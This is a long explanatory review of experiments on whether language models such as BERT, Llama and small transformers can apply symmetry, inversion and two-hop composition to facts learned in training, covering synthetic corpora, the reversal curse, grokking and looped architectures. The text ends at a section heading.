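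The team therefore trained BERT from scratch on program-generated text, so they knew every fact it had seen. Because the questions had the same form as the training text, the test needed no added component.

### One symmetry item and one composition item

The training text consists of bare triples, and BERT reads each one separately. It learns to predict randomly hidden words from the words that remain. The vocabulary has 5,000 entities and 500 relations, plus attributes that act as words like "fast" or "big". All of these are arbitrary symbols, so the real names below are only illustrations.

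Each corpus covers one rule, in 20 versions with different relations. The program generates facts that serve as premises and the conclusions that follow from them. The training text contains all the premises and 90% of the conclusions, and the other 10% form the test. The program also adds random facts whose relations follow no rule, because a model that has learned a rule should recognize where it doesn't apply.

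The symmetry corpus contains most couples in both directions, so BERT might read (Michelle, married to, Barack) and, elsewhere in training, (Barack, married to, Michelle). For the Curies, it reads only (Pierre, married to, Marie). The test item is "Marie married to" followed by a blank, and the answer is Pierre. To fill it in correctly, BERT must have stored the fact about the Curies and learned from the other couples that marriage holds in both directions.

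The family from the start can also illustrate composition. BERT trains on (Bob, has mother, Alice) and (Alice, has father, Jim). For most other families it also trains on a third fact, which names the child's grandfather, but for Bob that fact is missing. The test item is "Bob has grandfather" followed by a blank. To fill in Jim, BERT has to connect him to Bob through Alice, whom the item doesn't mention. It must also have learned from the other families that a mother's father is a grandfather, since the text never states that rule and "grandfather" is just another symbol.

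BERT ranks every word it could put in the blank. If there are m right answers, the score is the share of the top m words that are right, so a single right answer has to come first. A random choice among 5,000 entities would be right about 0.02% of the time.

| Rule | Example | Precision on held-out conclusions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | A number is even, so it is divisible by 2 | 98 |
| Symmetry | Pierre is married to Marie, so Marie is married to Pierre | 98 |
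| Inversion | Paris is the capital of France, so France has the capital Paris | 87 |
| Implication | Kevin has flu, so Kevin has a cough and a fever | 81 |
| Negation | Jupiter is big, so Jupiter is not small | 21 |
| Composition | Bob's mother is Alice and her father is Jim, so Bob's grandfather is Jim | 0.01 |

Composition is the only rule here that needs two stored facts, and BERT did no better than guessing on it. Forgetting doesn't explain the failure, because in an earlier draft of the paper, *Pre-trained Language Models as Symbolic Reasoners over Knowledge?* (2020), BERT reproduced the training facts essentially perfectly and still failed on the held-out ones. Longer training did not help, nor did using any number of layers from 1 to 12. BERT also failed on the draft's easier version, which used a single relation throughout, such as "faster than".

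The result is specific to this small model and this kind of text. Detkov and colleagues found that some later models answer many two-hop questions from memory.

### A richer corpus for composition

Real facts have more structure than random triples. Planes are faster than cars and cars are faster than bikes, and this holds for nearly every plane, car and bike. Kassner and colleagues built a corpus with this structure by sorting entities into groups of ten. If one plane was faster than one car, all ten planes were faster than all ten cars. They also added facts stating which entities belonged to the same group. BERT's precision on composition then rose to a peak of 76%.

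The groups may have let BERT answer correctly with less reasoning than the score suggests. If the program held out single conclusions at random, BERT would have seen nine of the ten planes outrun a given bike, and could have guessed the tenth without using any facts about cars. To prevent this, the earlier draft held out every conclusion linking the outer two groups for 10% of the group trios, and it still reported that BERT learned the rule. However, grouping alone was not enough in that draft, and the text also had to state who belonged to which group. So the 76% shows that BERT can learn two-hop conclusions when the text is rich enough, but it is weak evidence that BERT looked up one fact and then another.

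### A model that treated almost every relation as symmetric

BERT could have scored 98% on symmetry and 87% on inversion without learning either rule, just by learning which entities go together. If it has learned only that Pierre and Marie go together, it will answer "Pierre" when asked about Marie, whatever the relation, which is correct. Similarly, a model that has read (Egypt, has capital, Cairo) can complete "Cairo is the capital of" with "Egypt" without knowing that the two relations are inverses.

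The random facts showed that BERT treated almost every relation as symmetric. If the corpus contains (Germany, random relation, China), nothing in it suggests that the reversed fact is true, but BERT predicted it anyway when the team swapped the two entities. The symmetry test could not detect this because it included only symmetric relations.

Kassner and colleagues then added relations that contradict symmetry, linking A to B and B to some C other than A, so that swapping gives a wrong answer. With this counter-evidence in the training text, precision on inversion fell from 87% to 17%. The counter-examples may also have made the corpus harder in other ways, so 17% may underestimate what BERT had learned about inverse relations. But most of the 87% evidently depended on a tendency to swap that counter-examples could disrupt. In the earlier draft, BERT still preferred symmetric answers to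 the test items despite such examples in its training text, and it never learned some of those examples.

BERT showed a similar weakness with negation. It learned which pairs of opposites occur together, but not what "not" means. Precision rose from 21% to 91% when the team cut the number of attributes to 125. But when they added random facts about attributes that had no opposites, with and without "not", BERT tended to predict both the fact and its negation for 38% of them.

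Knowledge-graph embedding models can make the same kind of error as BERT. They represent each entity and relation as a list of numbers, and predict missing facts by arithmetic on the lists. *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2026) examines one such model, PairRE, in which symmetry depends only on the relation's numbers. Once PairRE has learned from some pairs that a relation is symmetric, it treats the relation as symmetric for every entity, even if that is true for only part of the data.

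A test of any rule needs to include cases where the rule doesn't hold and measure how often the model applies it anyway. Clark and colleagues' RuleTaker did something like this by making half of its answers "false".

### Why reversing a fact came so easily to BERT

BERT's training gave it practice at the skill the symmetry test requires. Training hid words at random, so BERT sometimes had to predict "Pierre" from "married to Marie". Chatbots learn to predict only the next word, so "Pierre is married to Marie" teaches them to produce Marie from Pierre but not the reverse.

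*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested how much this matters. As in the 2020 experiment, the models saw many facts in both directions and had to reverse others that they had seen in only one. On three sets of invented facts, models trained to fill in hidden words reversed 100%, 60.2% and 86.4% of the held-out facts, while models trained only to predict the next word scored near zero. When the training never hid the first entity, the models that filled in hidden words scored 0% on all three sets.

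They also looked inside the networks, where a fact and its reverse seemed more like separate entries than one shared representation. If BERT worked the same way in 2020, it may have stored the reversed marriage as a second fact during training instead of applying a symmetry rule when asked.

Next-word models can learn what the relations mean, though. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models of this kind from scratch on invented families. At best, models that had read "A is the father of B" could name the son of A with over 95% accuracy, because the question kept A before B. Accuracy was far lower when the question began with B. For facts about jobs, the team included sentences in both orders, and the difference nearly vanished. They concluded that most reversal failures were caused by word order rather than a failure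 to understand "father" and "son".

The models also did worse on composition than on symmetry, even when the prompt contained the two facts they needed to combine. Scores on the grandfather rule were still near 0% after 50,000 training samples and reached 47.6% after 100,000, compared with about 95% for symmetry and inversion.

Changing the training text can also help. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a pretrained next-word model with a billion parameters from near zero to 50% on reversed facts. A high reversal score can also overstate what a model has learned. In *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning*, Wu, Yang and Wang (2023) found that BERT got about 99% of reversed facts right and GPT-3 near 0%. But BERT only had to classify sentences, while GPT-3 had to produce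 the answer. On a related task of combining lists of names, BERT tended to accept a sentence when its names had already appeared, whether or not the logic was right.

### The same rules in models trained on ordinary text

Kassner and colleagues also tested BERT and RoBERTa models pretrained on ordinary text. When a model completed "Ecuador shares borders with" by adding "Peru", they checked whether it completed "Peru shares borders with" by adding "Ecuador". They had the model compare the sizes of two countries or planets, in both orders, by choosing "larger" or "smaller". The table gives the number of consistent and inconsistent cases for whichever model was more consistent.

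| Relation | Consistent | Consistent and true | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares borders with | 152 | 152 | 2 |
| Is the capital of / has the capital | 59 | 59 | 1 |
| Is the opposite of | 179 | 170 | 71 |
| Is larger/smaller than (countries) | 54 | 23 | 99 |
| Is larger/smaller than (planets) | 9 | 9 | 36 |

The models' results on borders and capitals look nearly perfect, but these are the facts that Wikipedia is most likely to state in both directions. On sizes, where the text states fewer of the facts, the models were consistent in 35% of country pairs and 20% of planet pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. For example, one model completed both sentences about Brazil and Russia with "smaller".

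The models over-generalised about opposites, as they had on the synthetic corpora. When the team replaced "is the opposite of" with "is the same as", the models often gave the same answers, such as "high is the same as low". They had learned that "high" and "low" go together, which was enough to answer most questions about opposites.

### What the model could store, and the authors' limits

The team also measured how much a model remembers by shrinking BERT to a single layer and giving it more facts than it could hold. It recalled about 80% of the facts it had seen 100 times, and almost none of those it had seen fewer than 15 times. Facts that fitted a pattern were far easier to learn. When the corpus contained many similar facts, such as different birds flying, BERT learned a new one perfectly after a single appearance, and got about 80% of the exceptions, such as penguins diving. When each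 exception appeared ten times, BERT learned all the exceptions, but its recall of the regular facts dropped to about 90%.

The results for invented facts therefore depend on how often the training text states them and on the surrounding text. A test that states each premise once, in isolation, may measure memory rather than reasoning.

Kassner and colleagues describe their work as a first exploration. They used BERT-base, which has 12 layers, and smaller versions of it, but did not systematically study how model or corpus size affects the results. Their triples are much tidier than real text, in which a name may take several tokens and a relation may involve more than two things. Each corpus also contains only one rule, without other regularities that might help a model learn it. The success of the grouped corpus suggests that isolating the rules made the test harder in at least one respect.

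### Stating some facts and leaving others in the weights

*Leap-Of-Thought* (Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues, 2020) combines open-book and closed-book testing. In its example, a model has to judge whether a whale has a belly button. The prompt states that a mammal has a belly button, but the model must get the fact that a whale is a mammal from its weights. The prompt also contains distractors, such as the statement that a fish does not have a belly button, so the answer depends on which of the two classes whales belong to.

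They trained RoBERTa on about 31,000 such items, built from databases of common knowledge, and tested it on different animals and objects. In half of the training items, they deleted the statements about what belongs to which class. Without this step, the model learned to answer "false" whenever such a statement was missing. The correct answer is "true" for half of the test items, so guessing scores 50%.

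| Needed facts in the prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 65.2 |
| Only that mammals have belly buttons | 88.8 |
| Both | 99.7 |

The model could score 65.2% by knowing or guessing the answer outright. Stating one fact in the prompt added almost 24 points, so the model did combine the prompt with its weights. But this task is easier than composition in the 2020 corpora. The model chooses between true and false instead of among 5,000 entities, and the prompt names the bridge entity, "mammal", so the model only needs to check the link to whales rather than retrieve it.

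Talmor and colleagues then asked the model about each missing link separately, such as whether a whale is a mammal or a fish. When it got all the links for an item right, it answered the main question correctly 99.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 70.0% when it got some links wrong and to 13.0% when it got all of them wrong. Its wrong answers therefore came mostly from wrong facts, since a model that reasoned badly would make errors even when it knew the links. The model had links wrong in about 17% of cases, and adding the correct ones to the prompt raised its overall score from 88.8% to 98.3%.

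The model might still have learned about belly buttons in its earlier training, so the team repeated the test with meaningless properties it could not have learned about, such as belonging to "group-1". The model scored 76.9% overall, and 95.0% when its stored links were right.

A second task used counting. The prompt might say that the Beatles have four members and name some of them, and the model had to judge whether another person was a member. Naming some of the members raised accuracy from 64.1% to 73%. When the prompt named all four, the model correctly rejected anybody else 99.7% of the time. But it did so even if one of the four was Mick Jagger, so it counted the listed names without checking them against the facts in its weights.

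### One mechanism for right and wrong conclusions

BERT's tendency to reverse every fact raises the question of whether correct and false generalisation have the same cause. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that they do. They trained five pretrained models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on facts about 100 invented people. In one set, each person lives in one of five cities and speaks the language paired with that city. For each city, the training text gives the language of four residents and only the city of the other 16. They tested whether the models inferred the language of those 16. The rule linking city to language has the same form as Kassner and colleagues' implication rule.

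In other sets, the two facts had no real connection. For example, everybody born in Brazil might write programs in Assembly. One set kept the cities but gave each a wrong language. The score is the average rank of the intended answer among ten candidates, where 0 means the model ranked it first.

| Model | City and its language | City and a wrong language | Country and programming language | Job and disliked colour | Sport and music |
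|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Real connections were easiest, probably because the models had already learned which languages go with which cities. But the models also learned most of the arbitrary connections from four people each. Five of the ten candidates are languages, so a model that ranked the languages first but in random order would average a rank of 2. The models did better than that in 17 of the 20 results for unconnected facts. The numbers are somewhat inflated, since the team tried several training speeds and reported the one with the best test result. With 500 real people and random pairs of birthplaces and sports, the average ranks were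 0.68 to 3.30, compared with 4.5 for guessing among the ten sports.

Huang and colleagues use the term "hallucinations" for the conclusions about Assembly. These conclusions are false, but nothing in the training text distinguishes them from the conclusions about languages, because in both cases all four people with the first property also had the second.

To explain the effect, the team analysed a transformer with one attention layer and no feed-forward blocks. Its score for an answer is the sum of a number for the person and a number for the relation. The numbers for people form a table with a row for each answer and a column for each person. Suppose that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that the training text says only that Raul lives in Paris. In simplified form, the table is this:

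| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

The training text doesn't determine x, so many tables fit it equally well. Training by small steps tends towards the table that is smallest by a certain measure. If the model stores the table directly, the measure is based on the sum of the squared entries, here 3 + x². This sum is smallest when x is 0, so the model learns nothing about Raul's language.

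Real transformers instead store such a table as the product of two others. Training then favours a small nuclear norm, a measure that is low when a few patterns account for the whole table. For this table, the norm is √((x − 1)² + 4) for x up to 1, and it grows after that. It falls from about 2.24 at x = 0 to its minimum of 2 at x = 1, where Raul's column is a copy of Alice's, so the model predicts that Raul speaks French. If Alice programmed in Java instead, the arithmetic would be the same, and the model would predict that Raul does too.

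Huang and colleagues proved a version of this for any number of people. Let m₁ be the number of people per city whose language the text gives, and m₂ the number whose language it leaves out. If training separates every stated answer from the wrong ones by a margin of at least 1, the margin for the unstated answers is at least the smaller of 1 and √(m₁/m₂). With m₁ = 4 and m₂ = 16, it is at least 0.5. One complete example per city is enough to make the margin positive. In a small experiment, both models fitted the training text, but only the one that stored two tables learned the unstated answers.

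The proof covers one layer with fixed attention, and the team leaves deeper models to future work. The preference for few patterns would also fit the 2020 results. In the grouped corpus, ten entities share nearly all their facts, so the model can fill in the missing conclusions by copying a pattern from one entity to another. In the original composition corpus, no one else shares Bob's facts, so the model has no similar person to copy from.

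Copying from similar entities can also damage facts that a model has already learned. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that a model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan after it learned that "Bergadena", an invented but city-like name, is in Greece. Learning the same fact about a code, "Loc_fcfb42", did not cause such mistakes, even when the model learned many new facts.

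## Testing models on invented facts they learned in training

Kassner and colleagues trained a small BERT from scratch on invented facts, and it failed to combine two of them. More recent studies have taught invented facts to full-sized language models, or kept training small next-word transformers long after they had memorised their training text. Some of these models do combine facts, depending on how the researchers taught them.

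### How to run the test

Balesni, Korbak and Evans published a careful version of the test in 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse*, and revised it in 2025 as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They make up chains of three entities. In one, Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. Most of the names are ordinary English words that a model's earlier training doesn't connect in this way.

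The researchers write each fact in 30 different wordings, since a model that reads one sentence many times may memorize the sentence without learning the fact. They put the two facts of each chain in separate documents, then fine-tune an existing language model (train it further) on these documents. The model also has to learn what a two-hop question looks like, so for some chains the training text includes the question and its answer, both with and without written reasoning. For the test chains, it includes only the separate facts.

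After training, the researcher asks the model four questions about each test chain. If Russ's spouse is Hay, the first two questions are who Russ's spouse is and where Hay was born. The other two both ask where Russ's spouse was born, but in one the model writes out its reasoning and in the other it gives only the answer. These checks rule out different explanations of the result.

| Precaution | What it rules out |
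|---|---|
| Invented people and facts | The model had read the answer before |
| The two facts in separate documents | The model linked Russ to Showing because they appeared together |
| Many wordings of each fact | The model memorised a sentence, not the fact |
| Asking for each fact alone | The model never learned one of the facts |
| Asking with written reasoning | The model misunderstood the question |
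| Rejecting answer-only replies that name Hay | The model wrote out the first hop |
| Allowing only valid answers | The model failed because it used a word that wasn't an option |
| Comparing with shuffled answers | The model did well by learning which answers are common |

Suppose a test has 200 chains like Russ's, with birthplaces spread evenly over 20 cities, so that a guess is right 5% of the time. The model names the right spouse in 196 chains and the right birthplace in 194. It gets both right in 190 chains, including Russ's, and the researcher drops the other ten. With written reasoning, the model gets 181 of the 190 two-hop questions right (95%). When it gives only the answer, it gets 11 right. Guessing would get 9.5 right on average, give or take about three, so 11 is no evidence of reasoning.

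Accuracy can miss a weak effect. Suppose the model gives Showing, the right answer for Russ, a probability of 15% and another city 20%. Its answer counts as wrong, but 15% is three times the probability under an even guess. Loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right answer, reflects this difference. It is −ln 0.15 ≈ 1.9 here, compared with −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0 for an even guess. Balesni and colleagues compare the average loss on the right answers with the average loss after shuffling the answers among the questions. If the two are equal, the model has no usable information about which city goes with which person.

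### Two invented facts, or one invented and one real

Balesni and colleagues ran the test on models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models could combine two invented facts when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to give only the answer, their accuracy was about 0%, and their loss was no better than on shuffled answers. Llama 3 8B did well with a chain of thought only if its training included examples of written reasoning, but no mixture of examples raised its answer-only score above chance.

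Storing the two facts in the wrong order across layers could explain only about half of the failures, and the models still failed when Balesni and colleagues forced the right order. They also rewarded a model during training for representing the bridge entity internally partway through the question. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

Putting both facts of a chain in the same training document brought Llama 3 8B's answer-only score above zero. Adding details about Russ and Hay, such as their heights and their love of climbing, barely lowered the score. Adding facts from three other chains lowered it more, and adding facts from ten brought accuracy down to chance, although the loss stayed better than chance. The above-zero score is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model trained on a document where the name "Russ" comes before the city "Showing"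 can learn to predict the city directly from the name.

Llama 3 8B also scored above zero when the two facts were in the prompt among ten decoy chains. This is hard for models of its size. In the open-book test in *Physics of Language Models*, only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

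The most informative result came from mixing invented and real facts. Balesni and colleagues built 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each and taught them to Llama 3 8B. In one set, an invented person named Nadia Hassan-Virtanen has Scala as her favourite programming language. The model already knew who created Scala and when. They then asked questions such as when Nadia's favourite language came out.

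| Question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The invented fact alone | Over 99% |
| The real fact alone | About 65% |
| Both combined, answer-only | About 20% |

A model that combined facts perfectly would have scored about 65%, because it doesn't know all the real facts it would need. Llama 3 8B got about a third of the way to that score. Balesni and colleagues consider the result definitive evidence of latent two-hop reasoning because no shortcut connects an invented person to a release year. A few items might contain a hint, as in another of their examples, where Nadia Virtanen has a Finnish surname and was born in Finland. But a surname wouldn't help a model guess someone's favourite programming language.

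Earlier studies disagreed about whether language models can do latent two-hop reasoning, and Balesni and colleagues attribute this to flaws in the tests. A model may answer a question about real facts correctly because it has memorised the answer or because the two facts often appear together in its training text, so these tests can overstate its ability. Tests that use only invented facts can understate it, because a few rounds of fine-tuning on isolated facts are quite unlike the way a model learns about the world.

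Balesni and colleagues suggest that the failure is related to the form of the bridge entity. When a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output, but when it learns where Hay was born, "Hay" is an input. A two-hop question requires the model to use the same internal numbers for both, and numbers that are good for producing a word may be bad for looking something up. A chain of thought avoids this problem because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it as an ordinary word. Balesni and colleagues don't explain why one real fact is enough to help.

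### Training far past memorisation

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) had found a similar pattern in small transformers trained from scratch and had traced it through the layers. They gave each of 2,000 invented entities 20 random facts, 40,000 in total. During training, the network saw 5% of these only on their own, never as part of a two-hop example. I will call these isolated facts and the other 38,000 practised facts. In the main experiment, the training data contained about 274,000 two-hop examples built from practised facts, or 7.2 per practised fact.

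The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it got at most 9.2% of new combinations of practised facts right. Wang and colleagues kept training for about 50 times as long, and the score rose to almost 100%. Researchers call such late improvement grokking. On combinations of isolated facts, the network still scored zero after 2 million steps, although it could recall each of those facts on its own.

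How fast the network improved depended on the number of two-hop examples per fact. With 18 examples per fact, it reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities while keeping the number of examples per fact fixed made no such difference.

Wang and colleagues explain the late improvement by how much the network has to store. A network that memorises everything must hold the 40,000 facts and the 274,000 two-hop answers, about 314,000 items. A network that combines facts needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Training includes a mild pressure towards smaller weights, so it slowly favours the solution that stores less. Stronger pressure sped up the change, as expected under this explanation.

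They then looked for the two hops inside the eight-layer network. One method, the logit lens, shows which word the network would produce if it stopped at a given layer. Another replaces the numbers at one position with those from a slightly different question and checks whether the answer changes. By layer 5, the network had retrieved the bridge entity from the first fact. The layers above then used it and the second relation to retrieve the answer.

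This explains why the model fails to combine isolated facts. If Russ's chain consisted of isolated facts, the lower layers would still find Hay. The upper layers would then need the fact that Hay was born in Showing, but training wouldn't have stored a copy in those layers, because the lower layers can answer questions about Hay alone. A standard transformer can't return to its lower layers after the first hop, so the second fact must be retrievable in the upper layers.

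A comparison task supports the explanation. For example, the network learned the ages of invented people and had to say which of two people was younger. This also takes two facts, but neither look-up depends on the other, so the lower layers can do both at once. After long training, the network answered correctly even about isolated facts. The obstacle was therefore having to look up one fact after the other, rather than needing two facts.

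Wang and colleagues also built a harder version of the comparison task, with so many facts that a solver had to search for the relevant ones. The small network scored 99.3% using the facts stored in its weights. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which saw the facts only in the prompt, scored between 11.3% and 37.3%, while guessing would give 33.3%. The test favored the small network because it had trained at length on these same facts.

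The layer explanation may also account for the result with Scala. In all 17 sets, the invented fact was the first hop and the real fact was the second. Ordinary text probably uses real facts about Scala in many combinations, which could have made them available to the upper layers. Balesni and colleagues gave each of their invented bridge entities only one two-hop example, far fewer than Wang and colleagues' network needed.

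### Training on related facts together

If a model must see facts in combination, training on related documents side by side might help. Prato, Sodhani and colleagues tested this with small Llama and Gemma models in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025). Training software often packs several documents into one sequence to save computing time. The team trained the models further on the Wikipedia articles behind HotpotQA and a similar benchmark, 2WikiMultiHopQA, with each sequence holding either one article or several listed for the same question. The models then learned to answer the benchmark questions without the articles.

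| Model | Benchmark | One article per sequence | Two | Six | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | HotpotQA | 58.6 | 63.7 | 62.9 | 57.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 69.8 | 75.1 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HotpotQA | 56.7 | 64.9 | 67.5 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 62.3 | 76.4 | 79.2 | 77.3 |

Packing a moderate number of articles into each training sequence raised accuracy, but only if the model could attend from one article to another and the team regrouped the articles in every round of training. Large groups made the models worse at remembering the articles. With ten articles per sequence, Gemma got the content wrong for 47.4% of the HotpotQA articles whose titles it recalled correctly, compared with 15.5% without packing.

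These results provide little evidence about the upper layers. Prato and colleagues call the task latent because the prompt contains no articles, but the models write out the articles they recall before they answer, so it is a closed-book test with a chain of thought. Packing also helped the models choose the right articles to recall, so part of the gain came before they combined any facts. And since the articles are real, the models may have already known some of the answers.

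For a cleaner test, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. A two-hop question might ask when somebody's friend was born. The training text also contained two-hop statements about one group of people, in various formats. The other group appeared only in single biographies, and their friends and enemies also belonged to this group.

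| Added to the training text for the first group | Two-hop, first group | Two-hop, second group | Single facts, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 1 | 1 | 97 |
| Two-hop sentences that name the bridge entity | 2 | 2 | 89 |
| Two-hop sentences that leave it out | 54 | 1 | 75 |
| Two-hop triples that leave it out | 71 | 1 | 40 |
| Sentences and triples of both kinds | 76 | 1 | 82 |

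Models scored no higher than 2% on questions about the second group in any format. Low recall of single facts (also in %) could explain part of the failure in some rows, but in the first row the models recalled 97% of the facts and still scored 1%. The higher scores for the first group don't necessarily show reasoning, because the training text had already stated two-hop conclusions about these people and the models may have recalled some of them whole. Karmim and colleagues think the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts. Scores on three-hop questions stayed at 1–2% for both groups.

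### Which of the two facts causes the failure

Wang and colleagues tested chains in which both facts were isolated, so their results can't show which hop caused the failure. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of data but tested all four combinations of practised and isolated facts. A standard eight-layer transformer learned to answer when the second fact was practised, even if the first was isolated, but failed throughout training when the second was isolated. The layer explanation predicts this, since the lower layers hold every fact and only the second hop needs the upper ones.

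The team also examined what the upper layers learn from a single fact. When the network processes "Hay was born in", the lower layers find the answer, "Showing", and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. A single matrix multiplication reproduced this step almost perfectly. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive "Hay" instead and have to look up Hay's birthplace, which training on single facts never taught them to do.

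To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained only the upper layers a little further on isolated facts, presented as the internal numbers that the lower layers produce. The training included no two-hop examples, yet scores on the failing combinations rose substantially. This is stronger evidence than the observations inside the network, because changing the supposed cause changed the result.

Their other remedy was a looped transformer, which runs the same layers twice. A fact the network can look up on the first pass should then also be available on the second, without an extra copy. The table gives accuracy in % for a GPT-style looped network on invented symbols and on sentences derived from Wikidata, a database of real facts.

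| First fact | Second fact | Looped, symbols | Looped, Wikidata sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100 | 100 |
| Isolated | Practised | 97 | 98 |
| Practised | Isolated | 97 | 79 |
| Isolated | Isolated | 84 | 66 |

The isolated facts were a random 5% of all facts, so almost every entity also had practised facts. If Hay's birthplace was isolated, the network had probably still seen Hay as a bridge entity in questions about Hay's job or school. That makes the test easier than one with entirely unfamiliar bridge entities.

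### Passing the bridge entity on as a word

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran that harder test in *DiscoLoop*. They made two separate groups of 500 entities and used only one group in two-hop training. A plain looped transformer got 71.1% of new combinations right in the group used in two-hop training and 8.3% in the other. It had only two training examples per fact used in that training, compared with 7.2 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which may have contributed to the lower scores.

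After the first pass, the network identified the right bridge entity with a probability of almost 100% in both groups. But its internal numbers for the entity were quite unlike the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word when it enters the network. Fu and colleagues blended the embedding into the internal numbers between the passes, without further training. With a 10% share of the embedding, the score in the unpractised group rose from 8.3% to 25.9%, and with a share of about half, both groups scored close to 100%. This fits Balesni and colleagues' suggestion that a bridge entity in its output form works poorly as an input.

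DiscoLoop builds this step into the network at every position, and Fu and colleagues report nearly perfect scores for it in both groups. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, could not reproduce this result. In 32 runs, their version never learned to combine facts in the unpractised group. The network computed a draft answer on the first pass and copied it on the second, so it did not need the bridge entity. When they removed the added step at the answer position, two runs reached 97% and 100%. The original paper omits some training settings, and Zhang and Chen don't know which of them might explain the difference.

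They then designed looped networks, called Baton, that put the bridge entity's embedding in a separate slot for the second pass to read. The Baton-H version fills the slot from the network's ordinary predictions. Baton-Q and Baton-Q₀ instead use a separate stream of numbers that has no prediction task of its own, and they differ in where they place the slot.

Most earlier experiments, including Wang and colleagues', trained the network only on the answer to each sentence, whereas a language model learns to predict every token. For example, a language model has to learn to predict the word after "Russ's spouse's", even though it might be "birthplace" or "job" and nothing in the sentence determines which. Zhang and Chen wanted to know whether this flaw in the earlier experiments mattered. The table shows accuracy in % on the unpractised group, averaged over four or six runs. The peak is the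 best average over a stretch of training, and the final score is the average near the end.

| Network | Answers only: peak | Answers only: final | Every token: peak | Every token: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baton-H | 100 | 96–100 (range) | 0 | 0 |
| Baton-Q | 85 | 29 | 69 | 12 |
| Baton-Q₀ | 99 | 99 | 78 | 49 |

A standard transformer, a plain looped transformer and DiscoLoop never exceeded 1.2% under either kind of training. Zhang and Chen attribute the differences to three conditions. Both hops must use the same look-up that answers single facts, the bridge entity must reach the second pass as an embedding, and the answer position must not be able to copy a draft answer.

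Baton-H breaks the look-up condition when it trains on every token, because the position that should produce "Hay" must also predict the next word, "birthplace". Removing that one prediction task raised its peak score from 0% to 93%, though the score later fell to 6%. Baton-Q breaks the copying condition. Its slot can contain the answer to a single-fact sentence, so the network gradually learns to copy from the slot instead of looking up isolated facts.

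The team gave Baton-Q₀ the bridge entity as raw internal numbers instead of an embedding, and predicted the result before running the test. The network still identified the right entity in at least 99.9% of the questions, but its final accuracy in the unpractised group was at most 3%. Storing facts where both hops can reach them is therefore not enough if the bridge entity is in the wrong form.

Baton-Q₀ meets all three conditions and still declined when it trained on every token. At the end of training, it recalled every fact and found the bridge entity for at least 86% of the questions in nearly every run. Inserting the correct bridge entity raised its accuracy by at most 18 points. The failure was in the second hop, although the network could still do the same look-up for a single-fact question. Neither missing facts nor a missing copy of the facts in the upper layers can explain this,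 since both passes use the same weights.

Part of the decline came from randomness in the next words of the training sentences. Replacing each observed next word with the actual next-word frequencies in the training set raised the average final score from 49% to 73%. In another version of the experiment, removing every prediction task except the answer from the two-hop sentences kept the final score at 99–100% in all six runs. Zhang and Chen know which tasks cause the decline in that version, but not how those tasks change the second hop.

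Their networks are tiny, with about 3.4 million parameters, and every sentence follows one of two templates, so the decline may not occur in large language models. In four of the six runs that trained on every token, Baton-Q₀ peaked at 89–98% before it declined, so a single test at the end would have missed most of what it had learned. Wang and colleagues' network instead learned to combine facts late, and a test at 14,000 steps would have found almost no ability to do so. Researchers who train their own model should therefore measure both two-hop accuracy and recall of the single facts throughout training.

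## Testing models on real facts they already know

Researchers who can't train a model, or who want to know what it can do as released, have to test it on facts that are already in its weights. Completing the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" requires two such facts. The researcher first tests each one separately ("The singer of 'Superstition' is", "The mother of Stevie Wonder is"), then gives the model the combined prompt and has it answer without writing out its reasoning. As in the tests on invented facts, the researcher drops the question if the model gets either fact wrong.

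Each of the three prompts needs its own conversation, because a model that has just written "Stevie Wonder" can copy the name from its context. Each fact should have only one answer and should not change over time, or a model with older training data will seem not to know it. Chat models tend to reason in writing by default, so the researcher has to tell the model to fill in a blank and has to reject replies that name the bridge entity.

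### The compositionality gap

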